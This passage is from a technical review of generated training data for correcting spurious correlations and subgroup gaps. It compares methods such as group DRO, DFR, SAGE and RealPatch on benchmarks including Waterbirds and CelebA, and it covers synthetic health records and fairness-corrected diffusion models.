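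They attribute the difference to the schedule, but the two schedules also give the real data very different weight. Real slices are about 1% of the mixture, but they make up the entire second stage of the two-stage version. Drawing real slices more often in the mixture would have shown how much of the difference comes from weight and how much from order.

The two-stage classifier also beat one trained on all 58,499 real slices, which scored 0.172 in the worst group. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold reduction in real data, but their generator had itself trained on 62,829 other real slices from the same collection. It is also unclear how well balanced the generated set was, because a separate classifier recognised the requested age group in only about a third of the generated slices they checked, compared with the fifth expected from guessing among the five groups.

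### Keeping the second stage from undoing the first

Fine-tuning on biased real data can teach the classifier the old shortcut again. In From Fake to Real, Qraitem and colleagues limited this by tuning the second stage carefully, in some cases with a learning rate of one billionth, which would barely change the network. When Basu and colleagues ran the method's published code on a CelebA training set with a bias ratio of 99.9%, worst-group accuracy was only 22.8%.

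Basu and colleagues refit only the last layer on real images. With images from the same stock generator, they reached 77.1% on that version of CelebA. The comparison isn't exact because their prompts and training loss also differ.

A cleaner comparison uses the same set of Clustered DreamBooth images for all pretraining. At the 99.9% bias ratio on CelebA, refitting the last layer gave 81.8%, while fine-tuning with group DRO gave 64.4%. The gap was smaller on Waterbirds, with 84.2% and 81.8%. Fine-tuning the whole network did not do worse when the real data were balanced. On the original CelebA, it gave 88.8% with equal numbers of real images from each subgroup, compared with 85.0% for refitting the last layer on all the real images.

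Refitting the last layer on real images is safe partly because it changes little. Before the classifier was trained on any real images from the training set, its worst-group accuracy was 87.4% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, and refitting raised these to 88.1% and 84.1%. The real images made a large difference only on UTKFace, where accuracy rose from 66.9% to 76.0%. The generator had learned from real images of every subgroup, so the first stage had already used them indirectly.

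SAGE trains the network on a mixture of real and generated images, then refits the last layer on generated images alone. Every image in that last step comes from the same source, so the source can't predict the label. SAGE generates the same number of images for each merged group of clusters. On Waterbirds, 12 images from each of the 39 groups make a set of 468.

This small set accounts for most of SAGE's improvement. Luo and colleagues trained a network on real images only, refitted its last layer on the generated set and got 88.6% on Waterbirds, 82.6% on CelebA and 73.4% on MetaShift. The full method, which also adds generated images to the main training, reached 89.5%, 85.7% and 79.1%. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that an ordinary network already recognises the birds and mainly needs a better last layer.

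These are the best results from three sizes of generated set. On Waterbirds, 312 images gave 84.1% and 624 gave 85.9%. SAGE is designed for people without subgroup labels, who would have no obvious way of knowing that 468 images was the best choice.

Luo and colleagues also refitted the last layer on balanced real images, which did slightly better than generated images on Waterbirds (89.7%) but much worse on CelebA (62.8%). The CelebA result is weak evidence about generated images, because it comes from a simplified version of DFR that uses a single balanced subset and omits the penalty on unhelpful features. The standard version reaches 88.3%. On MetaShift, 68 real images gave 69.5%, while 88 generated images gave 68.5% and 132 gave 73.4%.

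CAMEL avoids the shortcut within a single stage. Its generated images show every bird on both backgrounds, and its consistency loss discourages the classifier from learning a separate rule for real images. This may explain much of the rise from 76.9% to 89.1% with CycleGAN images. However, when Romiti and colleagues reran CAMEL's class-conditional objective without generated images, it also did well.

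### How much generated data to add

Generated data can make up for a shortage of real data, but too much of it teaches the classifier the generator's mistakes. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, analyse this trade-off by giving weight $\lambda$ to the error on generated data:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{generated}}$$

Their bound on the test error is U-shaped in $\lambda$. It first falls as the generated data stabilise the training, then rises as the difference between the two sources takes over. For kernel regression, a simpler method than a neural network, they derive the best number of generated examples $M^*$, up to a constant:

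$$M^*\asymp\Bigl(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\Bigr)^{\frac{4r}{16r+1}}N^{\frac{12r+1}{16r+1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of real examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in their labels, $D$ measures how far the generator is from the truth, and $r$ (at least ½) describes how smooth the fitted functions are. If the generator is perfect, $D=0$ and more generated examples are always better. Otherwise the exponent on $N$ is between 0.75 and 0.78, so sixteen times as many real examples require only eight or nine times as many generated ones.

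The theory concerns overall error. If it also applied to subgroups, it would imply using far more generated images per real one for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. But with that uneven mixture, whether an image is real or generated helps predict its label, so the best ratio for each subgroup separately could be a bad choice for the classifier as a whole.

*The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) shows the U-shape on a task of counting branches in images of plants. The average error was 1.069 branches with real images only. It was lowest, at 0.988, with seven generated images for each real one, a reduction of only 7.6%. The error stayed between 0.988 and 1.017 up to a ratio of about 18, and beyond 22 it was higher than with real images alone.

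The best amount of generated data can also depend on the measure. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) adds generated faces to help a classifier identify rare disorders from photographs. For one of its two models, the average accuracy per class peaked at 89.2%, up from 87.2%, while overall accuracy peaked with more generated data. The differences between amounts were small compared with the variation between training runs. The study also chose and evaluated its models on the same images, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

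Ibrahim and colleagues instead kept the 40,000 generated slices fixed and varied the number of real ones. A classifier trained on the generated slices and about 20,000 real ones matched the average score of one trained on all 58,499 real slices. Adding the generated slices to the full real set raised the average score from 0.784 to 0.852 and the worst group's score from 0.172 to 0.33. They say the generated slices did harm when mixed with only 500 real ones. But they compared that mixture with the full real set and never trained a classifier on 500 real slices alone, so the generated slices may have helped there too.

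Even a perfect generator may add little if it only changes the proportions of the data. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, study tables of medical and financial data in which one class is rare. If the rare class has share $\pi_1$ and somebody adds generated examples with total weight $w$, the log-odds that an ideal classifier gives the rare class rise by

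$$\delta(x)=\log\frac{\pi_1+w}{\pi_1}+r(x)$$

The first term is the same for every $x$, so a class weight or a different cut-off would have the same effect. The second term, $r(x)$, is distortion, and it is zero only if the generator reproduces the rare class exactly. For a complication that affects one patient in fifty, adding examples until the classes are equal multiplies every patient's odds by 49, which doesn't help to tell patients apart. Across 91 methods of generating examples, the median gain over simple remedies was below 0.01 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

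The formula describes a classifier that has learned the true proportions of its training distribution. New variations could still help a large network that has instead memorised 56 waterbirds. Also, most of the 91 methods interpolate between existing examples, whereas Stable Diffusion draws on pictures from outside the dataset.

The number of generated images seems to matter less when the classifier is pretrained on them alone and then trained on real images, as in Basu and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds. Extra generated images then lengthen pretraining without diluting the real data.

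## Generated data compared with methods that use only real data

Whether generated images do better than the real-data methods depends mostly on how many real images of the rare subgroup exist. Basu and colleagues compared Clustered DreamBooth with group DRO and with SELF, a form of last-layer retraining that selects its own examples. They used the standard training sets and versions with a bias ratio of 99.9%. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on the standard set, then at 99.9%.

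| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% / 29.0% | 47.8% / 31.7% | 74.3% / 31.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% / 23.5% | 88.9% / 27.2% | 81.6% / 30.5% |
| SELF | 93.0% / 25.5% | 83.9% / 45.6% | 65.9% / 0.6% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% / 84.2% | 84.1% / 81.8% | 76.0% / 60.5% |

On the standard sets, group DRO leads Clustered DreamBooth by three to six points. The CelebA lead is a difference of only about nine blond men, but group DRO leads on all three datasets. At 99.9%, Clustered DreamBooth leads by 30 to 61 points, and group DRO does slightly worse than ordinary training.

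### Why the order reverses

At a bias ratio of 99.9%, only about five Waterbirds images have the unusual background, if Basu and colleagues kept all 4,555 images with the usual one. Sampling every subgroup equally often would then show the model each of those five images several hundred times in one pass through the data, which makes them easy to memorise. Group DRO gives them more weight instead, which has much the same effect.

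One reason Yazdan Parast and colleagues give for generating images is that the rare subgroup can be too small for reweighting to help. A generator has been pretrained on many pictures of birds on land, so it can add pictures that the dataset lacks.

The experiment probably overstates how badly real-data methods do. Basu and colleagues' ordinary network scored 29.0% on Waterbirds with a few unusual images, while Kirichenko and colleagues' network scored 38.4% with none. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 46.4% for ordinary training at a bias ratio of 100%. It also gives results for Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains a deliberately biased second network and gives more weight to the images on which this network does poorly. LfF scored 79.1% at a bias ratio of 95% and 61.5% at 100%. The 61.5% is far better than 23.5% but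 well below Clustered DreamBooth's 84.2%.

The comparison also leaves out DFR. It might have done well, because Kirichenko and colleagues' network had learned to recognise the birds even when the background matched the bird type in 100% of the training images. But DFR would have needed about a hundred real images of waterbirds on land, and someone who has those could add them to the training set.

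Clustered DreamBooth also had the advantage of more data, since its generator was trained on a huge collection of web images, while group DRO started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labeled photographs. When Basu and colleagues pretrained group DRO's network on the generated images, its score at the 99.9% bias ratio rose by 58 points on Waterbirds and 37 on CelebA. So group DRO can work at this ratio if the network has already been trained on suitable images.

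### Standard benchmarks, by use of subgroup labels

Few real problems have both a bias ratio of 99.9% and a known spurious feature. Luo and colleagues compare methods on the standard datasets and sort the methods by how much subgroup information they use. The table combines the worst-group accuracies from their two comparisons, one of methods that use real images and one of generative methods.

| Subgroup labels used | Method | Generates images? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
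|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Group DRO | No | 89.9% | 88.9% | – |
| Training | Clustered DreamBooth | Yes | 88.1% | 84.1% | – |
| Validation, to refit the last layer | DFR | No | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| | ASPIRE with DFR | Yes | 85.3% | 85.5% | – |
| Validation, to choose settings | JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.6% |
| | LfF | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | – |
| | CnC | No | 88.5% | 88.8% | – |
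| | DaC | No | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| | DDB | Yes | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| None | MaskTune | No | 86.4% | 78.0% | 66.3% |
| | DISC | No | 88.7% | – | 73.5% |
| | ASPIRE | Yes | 78.7% | 50.5% | – |
| | SAGE | Yes | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| | Ordinary training | No | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |

(The MetaShift score for DDB comes from Yazdan Parast and colleagues.)

JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a network briefly, then trains a second one on data in which the first one's mistakes appear more often. CnC uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of some images together and pushes others apart. DaC combines parts of real images from different classes. MaskTune hides the regions a trained network relies on, then trains it further. DISC looks for concepts whose link to the label is unstable. ASPIRE uses a language model and image editing to identify spurious features, then generates images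 without them.

When subgroup labels are available, generating data has no clear advantage on the two older benchmarks. DDB and DFR are level on Waterbirds, and DFR correctly classifies four or five more of the 180 blond men in CelebA. Generation does better on MetaShift, where DDB leads DFR by more than eight points. Every MetaShift test image shows a cat or dog with a shelf, a background missing from the training set, and the validation set has only 81 images, so DFR has little relevant data to learn from. But DaC comes within three points of DDB by recombining real images. The test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, so that difference is at most about eight animals.

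Without subgroup labels, SAGE has the best score on all three datasets, leading by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. This is the strongest result for generated data on the standard datasets. The setting is also common, because people often don't know which spurious feature their classifier has learned.

### Scores from different papers

Luo and colleagues did not run most of these methods themselves. They say they took the Waterbirds and CelebA scores from each method's own paper and the MetaShift scores from the DaC paper. But their Waterbirds score for group DRO is 89.9%, and Sagawa and colleagues published 91.4%, so the 89.9% must come from another source. Basu and colleagues' group DRO scores for the standard Waterbirds and CelebA datasets match the published ones to the decimal, so they were probably copied too.

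Small choices in training can change a score more than the choice of method does. When Luo and colleagues ran a simplified version of DFR on CelebA, they got 62.8%, more than 25 points below the published 88.3%. Most of the leads in the table are much smaller.

Results for ordinary training vary even more. Luo and colleagues report 73.2% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CelebA, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% and 79.7%. They tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on labeled validation data. Validation labels can therefore improve results a lot without a change in training method, and a generative method tuned on such labels should have to beat this stronger baseline.

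Simple subsampling is an even stronger baseline. It reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, using only 224 training images, and 85.6% on CelebA. These results are about the same as SAGE's and slightly better than Clustered DreamBooth's. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the benchmarks are too easy or reweighting methods make poor use of the rest of the data. If 224 images are enough, adding thousands of generated ones can help only a little on Waterbirds.

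Subsampling also has limits, scoring 68.9% on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, compared with 78.0% for group DRO. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that too few MultiNLI examples contain the spurious feature, a negation word, to justify discarding so much data.

Losing the subgroup labels for the validation set can undo a method's gains. In Luo and colleagues' table, JTT falls from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA without them, and LfF from 77.2% to 24.4%. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class, which requires only class labels, worked surprisingly well as a partial substitute. Men are 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so accuracy on the blond class mostly reflects women. Choosing by worst-class accuracy still rules out classifiers that rarely predict "blond", which tend to fail on blond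 men as well.

### RealPatch: pairing real images

Like CAMEL, RealPatch, the method of Romiti and colleagues, compares an image with its counterpart in another subgroup, but it takes the counterpart from the real images. It uses a technique from medicine and the social sciences, where researchers compare treated people with similar untreated ones. Here the "treatment" is the spurious feature, such as being male or having a water background.

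A pretrained network first turns each image into a list of features $X$. Logistic regression then estimates the image's propensity score, which is the probability that it has the spurious feature:

$$e_i=P(Z_i=1\mid X_i)$$

RealPatch can make these scores more or less extreme by dividing their log-odds by a constant, and then discards images whose score is too close to 0 or 1. A photograph that is almost certainly of a man has few close counterparts among the women, so any match would be poor. For each remaining image, RealPatch picks the one with the opposite attribute and the most similar features:

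$$j(i)=\arg\min_{j:\,Z_j\ne Z_i}\lVert X_i-X_j\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |e_i-e_j|\le\alpha\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the propensity scores and $\alpha$ sets how far apart two scores can be. The best settings for Waterbirds did not include this second limit. Matching runs in both directions, and an image can be matched with several others.

Romiti and colleagues check the matching by comparing each feature's average between the two groups. On CelebA, the difference was below a tenth of a standard deviation for 348 of 2,048 features before matching and 1,977 afterwards. Without the step that discards extreme scores, only 1,522 features were below that threshold after matching.

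The classifier then trains on all the images with CAMEL's class-conditional objective, plus a consistency loss on the matched pairs. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, undersampled |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional objective alone | 83.1% (3.7) | 83.0% (1.4) |
| CAMEL, rerun | 76.8% (18.0) | 81.5% (3.9) |
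| RealPatch | 84.4% (2.5) | 84.8% (0.9) |

RealPatch did better than the rerun of CAMEL and was far more stable. But CAMEL's original scores were 89.1% and 83.9% on somewhat different data splits, so a successful CAMEL run may match or beat RealPatch. Adding pairing to the class-conditional objective also improved results by less than two points.

Even that gain may come partly from tuning. Romiti and colleagues list 144 possible combinations of settings for training RealPatch's classifier on Waterbirds and 36 for the objective alone. The RealPatch list includes a consistency weight of zero, which gives the objective alone, so the search could select the simpler method whenever pairing did not help on the validation data.

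The pairs are also less exact than coupled sets. RealPatch matches images without using their class labels, and Romiti and colleagues note that pairs from CelebA often but not always have the same hair colour. If a blond woman is paired with a dark-haired man, the consistency loss penalises the classifier for predicting different hair colours. This may be why the search gave the consistency loss a weight of only 1 on Waterbirds, compared with 100 in CAMEL. Because RealPatch discards images with extreme scores, it may also seldom pair the images whose backgrounds mislead a classifier most.

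RealPatch can be used where training a CycleGAN is impractical. One test used 2,005 camera-trap photographs of two bird species at two locations, with 35 and 50 images in the rare subgroups. Romiti and colleagues considered this too little data to train a CycleGAN, although Goel and colleagues had trained one on 56 images. RealPatch reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 75.5% for the class-conditional objective, and narrowed the largest gap between subgroups from 14.3 to 11.4 points.

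Another test used imSitu, a set of photographs of people doing 211 activities. A separate model correctly predicted a person's gender from the classifier's predictions 76.8% of the time. Training on matched images reduced this to 68.8%, while the classifier's average precision fell from 41.1% to 38.7%. Balancing the number of men and women in each activity reduced the gender prediction rate only to 74.8% and lowered average precision to 34.6%, so matching evidently balanced more than those numbers.

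Like the other real-data methods, RealPatch cannot add anything that the dataset lacks.

### Retrieving real images

A pretrained generator learns from real pictures, so one could search for those pictures and train on them directly. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and retrieved real ones from LAION-2B, the two billion captioned pictures on which the generator had trained. To find the real images, they searched for class names in the captions or for pictures with similar CLIP features. They then filtered both sets the same way and fine-tuned a CLIP model on each.

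Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks. The difference was largest for recognising types of aircraft, where accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved ones. Accuracy was measured after fitting a new last layer on the task's own training set. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the result worse.

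Geng and colleagues looked for the cause by running the retrieved photographs partway through Stable Diffusion, which added its artifacts while keeping most of the content. Any amount of this processing reduced accuracy on aircraft, so artifacts are part of the cause. But photographs with fairly strong artifacts were still better training data than fully generated pictures, which often showed the wrong number of engines or wheels. Generated birds could have similar errors in the details that distinguish species.

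The study measured overall accuracy and left robustness and fairness to later work. Basu, Luo, Yazdan Parast and their colleagues don't include retrieved images in their comparisons, so it is unclear whether retrieval would close subgroup gaps as well as generation does. Finding the right images may also be harder for subgroups than for whole classes, because a caption is more likely to name an aircraft than to mention what a duck is standing on. Someone might have to check the backgrounds by hand.

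Geng and colleagues also say generation could still be useful because a generator can combine things that seldom or never appear together in its training data, such as a malignant lesion and a calibration chart. They add that generated data can stand in for a dataset that is private or that its owner won't release.

### Large pretrained models

Another way to use web images is to start with a classifier already trained on them. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-style models without training them on the benchmarks. Each model compared an image with captions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and assigned the image to the class whose caption matched it most closely.

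On CelebA, the models pretrained on DFN-5B, a filtered collection of web images and captions, had an average worst-group accuracy of 86.2%. This is about the same accuracy as SAGE and DDB achieved, and the models needed no CelebA training images, generated images or subgroup labels. A well-chosen pretrained model may make patching unnecessary, at least for hair colour.

The gaps return with two spurious features. In UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures, the classifier must tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, may match the wrong class. Three models with similar accuracy on ImageNet (83% to 85%) had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%.

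Using a larger model did not reliably help. Sarridis and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on UrbanCars in 12 pairs and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. Larger training sets and careful filtering were both associated with better worst-group accuracy. Models pretrained on the filtered collection DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models pretrained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, but the two averages cover different model designs, which may explain part of it.

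Generated images might help such models with UrbanCars, but the studies by Basu, Luo and Yazdan Parast and their colleagues all used ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), a study of real-data methods, used the same network for its photographic datasets. These studies therefore measured the benefit for a network design that is more than ten years old, and the benefit for a modern pretrained model could be much smaller.

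### Costs

Labelling subgroups is often the most demanding part of using the real-data methods. Group DRO and subsampling need a subgroup label for every training image, while DFR needs them only for the validation set. If labelling takes five seconds an image, the 1,199 validation images in Waterbirds take less than two hours and the 19,867 in CelebA take about 28. SAGE avoids this work, but Luo and colleagues had to fine-tune its generator for 100 passes through CelebA's 162,770 training images, using two graphics cards. SAGE's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is also 2.6 points below DFR's. Labelling therefore looks like the better choice when people know the spurious feature. The case for SAGE is stronger when they don't, because they can't label subgroups without knowing which feature defines them.

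DDB needs no subgroup labels for the training set, but Yazdan Parast and colleagues tuned it on labeled validation data. It also depends on a segmentation tool and an image generator, though they expect this dependence to matter less as both improve.

Subsampling requires the least computation. In Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, a pass through the data typically took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 minutes with either ordinary training or group DRO. Generative methods also need computation to make the images, and often to adapt the generator first.

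More adaptation improved accuracy in Basu and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over three datasets and both bias ratios, worst-group accuracy was 71.3% with prompts alone, 76.2% with one DreamBooth model per subgroup and 79.1% with Clustered DreamBooth. Clustered DreamBooth's 2.9-point gain over one model per subgroup required three to twenty times as many models, depending on the dataset.

Tuning is harder to compare. Basu and colleagues used the same classifier settings on every dataset, so their results did not depend on a search over labeled validation data. But they warn that image quality is sensitive to the generator's settings. Some of SAGE's settings also differ between datasets. On Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues merged clusters whose words were more than 2.5 times as similar as the average pair, but on CelebA and MetaShift they used a factor of 4. Someone without subgroup labels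 could not directly check such a choice.

Once labels are available, group DRO and subsampling are fairly insensitive to the choice of settings. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings on CelebA, and the five best were within 0.8 points of each other for group DRO, 2.7 for subsampling and 5.4 for ordinary training.

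## Synthetic patient records and text for underrepresented groups

Researchers also generate hospital records, exam results and online comments for groups that have too few real ones. Such data are harder to check than photographs, because anyone can see when a translated image no longer shows the bird, but similar errors in a column of generated heart rates aren't obvious. Bing, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* that above a certain quality, nobody can distinguish better generated time series from worse ones by eye. They instead train one classifier on generated records and another on real ones, test both on the same real patients, and compare the scores.

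Records are also harder to edit than images. A CycleGAN can replace a forest with a lake without changing the bird, but changing a patient's age from 40 to 80 should usually change the blood pressure and past diagnoses too. *FairTabGen* (2025) addresses this with a language-model prompt that puts age and gender first, 23 clinical features next, and length of hospital stay last, as the outcome.

### Interpolating between records

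An older method, SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), blends records that already exist. It picks a record $x$ from the small group and one of its nearest neighbours $x'$ in that group, then places a new record at a random point on the line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+u\,(x'-x),\qquad 0\le u\le 1$$

Suppose one patient is 50 years old with a systolic blood pressure of 120, and another is 60 with a pressure of 150. With $u=0.3$, SMOTE generates a patient who is 53 with a pressure of 129. Age and blood pressure increase together, so the record is plausible. But if only the second patient has diabetes, the new patient's diabetes value is 0.3, which has to be rounded to 0 or 1. SMOTE also can't produce a patient older than the oldest one in the group.

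Questionnaires raise a further problem because their items are meant to measure something together. *Beyond classification metrics* lists many mental health studies that used SMOTE and notes that none checked whether the interpolated answers preserve what the questionnaire measures.

### Conditional generators for health records

A conditional GAN gives both of its networks a label, such as the patient's ethnicity, along with the data. It can then learn from every patient but generate records only for the small group. Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues built one called CA-GAN for intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a Boston hospital database, in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness* (2025). They used 3,343 patients with acute hypotension (395 Black, 2,948 White) and 4,192 with sepsis (461 Black, 3,731 White). Each record covers 20 or 44 variables over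 two to three days.

To keep the variables consistent with each other, the generator's loss includes a penalty on every pair:

$$\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i}\bigl|r^{\text{generated}}_{ij}-r^{\text{real}}_{ij}\bigr|$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between variables $i$ and $j$. On the hypotension data, CA-GAN matched the distributions of single variables better than SMOTE or an earlier GAN did, with a median KL divergence of 0.006 compared with 0.034 and 0.027. On the sepsis data, CA-GAN and SMOTE tied at 0.023.

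Marchesi and colleagues then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether a sepsis patient's last blood lactate reading would exceed a clinical threshold. With real data only, the AUROC was 0.569 for Black patients and 0.652 for White patients. After the researchers added synthetic records of Black patients until the groups were equal in size, the AUROC was 0.620 for Black patients and 0.643 for White patients. The gap shrank from 0.083 to 0.023, mostly because predictions for Black patients improved.

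The improved model is still weak, since guessing would score 0.5. The researchers compared SMOTE only on data quality, not in the fairness test, and they didn't try copying or reweighting the records of Black patients, so a simpler method might have done as well.

Another of their experiments gives some reason to suspect this. They removed 80% of the female patients from the sepsis data and trained a network to predict women's readings. Its predictions of blood sodium were off by 32.7 units on average, compared with 3.8 for a network trained on generated data and 3.7 for one trained on all the real data. But blood sodium usually stays within several units of 140, so always guessing 140 would have been far more accurate than the first network. That network had apparently not trained properly on so few records, and repeating them might have helped. *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models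 for Augmenting Small Health Data*, which covers 13 datasets, likewise attributes most of the benefit of generated records to the larger sample rather than to anything new in them.

Bing and colleagues' generator, HealthGen, is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the record from it. It also generates the pattern of missing readings, which can itself be informative. They trained HealthGen on MIMIC-III, then tested classifiers that used six hours of readings to predict whether a patient would receive a given treatment between two and six hours later. Across five treatments, classifiers trained only on generated records had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.09 lower than those trained on real ones.

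Adding generated records to the real ones improved predictions for some small groups. A classifier trained on real data to predict who would receive colloid fluids did worse than guessing for patients with government insurance. Bing and colleagues added generated patients until every insurance type had the same number. This significantly raised the score for that group and for patients who paid for their own care, without lowering it for the others.

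Bing and colleagues compared their method with other generators, but again not with simple resampling. They ran everything five times, kept the run with the best downstream score, and calculated margins of error by resampling the generated data. Those margins leave out the uncertainty from having very few government-insured patients who received the treatment. The researchers say that the method doesn't help in general, because it needs a large initial gap and reasonably good predictions for the other groups.

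### Whether the records resemble the group

A generator that learns mostly from the majority may produce minority patients who look like majority patients. Smolyak, Welivita and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 20 real records from a group and asked for more, with prompts such as "generate data for 10 Asian patients". A separate model trained to tell the groups apart placed the records generated for Black and Hispanic patients between real records from the same group and real records from White patients. The generated records also lacked the moderate correlation between age and systolic blood pressure found in the Framingham Heart Study.

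For the prediction tests, Smolyak and colleagues trained models on 1,000 White patients and 100 from one other group, repeating each experiment 25 times. Adding generated records beat group weighting, separate models and SMOTE in most experiments. A prompt that named no group and used examples from the whole dataset worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from extra data of any plausible kind rather than from data about the group.

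That may be acceptable for a prediction score but not for every use. *The world’s oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, a study of perinatal mental health care for Aboriginal women, argues that a small dataset may reflect a locally distinct community and that generated records don't replace real diversity or proper consent.

### Correcting a diffusion model for spurious links

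A generator trained on biased records also learns the bias. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, fine-tune a diffusion model for a world in which the label is independent of attributes such as race. Their method, DR-Diff, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary diffusion model on the records, with each record's label and attributes in place of a text prompt.
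2. Give each record the weight $w=P(\text{label})/P(\text{label}\mid\text{attributes})$. If 90% of all law graduates pass the bar exam but only 60% of non-White graduates do, a non-White graduate who passed gets a weight of 1.5 and one who failed gets 0.25.
3. Add fresh noise $\epsilon$ to a record and let the trained model produce its estimate of that noise, $\hat\epsilon$.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model to predict $\hat\epsilon+w(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$, so that errors on unusual combinations count for more.

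Statisticians call an estimate doubly robust if it stays correct when either the model or the weights are correct. If the original model is right on average, $\epsilon-\hat\epsilon$ averages to zero and bad weights do no harm. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the correction still moves the estimate in the right direction. Sakurai and Yamanishi call this property only "pseudo" doubly robust.

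They prove that the correction reduces the error as long as every weight $w$ is below 2, because a fully trained copy's average error is $(1-w)$ times the original model's. They cap the weights at 1.9. At $w=1.9$, the copy overshoots and 90% of the error remains, with the opposite sign, so in theory the combinations with the highest weights would improve least.

The weights helped in practice. On artificial spiral-shaped data, DR-Diff reduced the median distance between generated and true examples of rare combinations from 4.79 to 3.66, close to the 3.77 that a weighted model trained from scratch achieved. In a separate test with random weights, the distance fell only from 4.57 to 4.23.

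Sakurai and Yamanishi then tried the method on two real datasets. LSAC, from the US Law School Admission Council, records who passed the bar exam. Jigsaw consists of online comments labeled toxic or not. For each training example that a classifier misclassified, they generated eight new ones, four with each label. The table compares this with copying the same examples four times (oversampling) and with reweighing, which adjusts how much each group and label counts. All results come from a single run. A false positive is a graduate who failed but was predicted to pass, or a harmless comment labeled toxic by the classifier. A true positive is a correct prediction of "pass" or "toxic".

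| Measure | Original | Oversampling | Reweighing | DR-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LSAC: White / non-White** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 92.1% / 75.5% | 91.0% / 77.7% | 92.2% / 59.2% | 91.6% / 77.7% |
| False positive rate | 89.7% / 38.5% | 63.8% / 33.3% | 84.5% / 99.0% | 74.9% / 31.3% |
| True positive rate | 99.0% / 85.4% | 95.6% / 85.4% | 98.7% / 100% | 97.2% / 83.9% |
| **Jigsaw: other comments / comments mentioning Black people** | | | | |
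| Accuracy | 91.5% / 75.8% | 91.1% / 75.3% | 91.4% / 74.2% | 91.3% / 76.2% |
| False positive rate | 2.7% / 10.8% | 3.9% / 15.8% | 2.9% / 3.1% | 2.8% / 7.4% |
| True positive rate | 42.6% / 46.5% | 49.2% / 55.8% | 43.2% / 24.7% | 41.9% / 40.3% |

On LSAC, plain oversampling did as well as DR-Diff for non-White graduates. The rates imply that the test set contains only 233 of them. Each method classified 181 correctly, compared with 176 for the original classifier. Oversampling also reduced the gap in false positive rates from 51 points to 31, compared with 44 for DR-Diff. Reweighing narrowed this gap most, but only because it predicted that almost every non-White graduate would pass. DR-Diff had higher overall accuracy than oversampling, 90.7% compared with 90.2%.

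On Jigsaw, DR-Diff reduced false alarms on comments mentioning Black people, but the classifier also caught fewer of the toxic ones. With oversampling, the classifier caught more of the toxic comments but raised more false alarms. Changing the classifier's cut-off for these comments would produce the same trade-off, and neither method changed accuracy on them by more than half a point. For comments mentioning men, where the gaps were already small, DR-Diff made little difference and oversampling increased false alarms.

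Sakurai and Yamanishi did not test records from an uncorrected diffusion model, so the results don't show what the correction contributes. The LSAC attributes also include the admission test score and undergraduate grades, so the method tries to remove even the link between test scores and passing. On Jigsaw, the method generates lists of 768 numbers that represent comments, so nobody can read the output.

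### Text from language models

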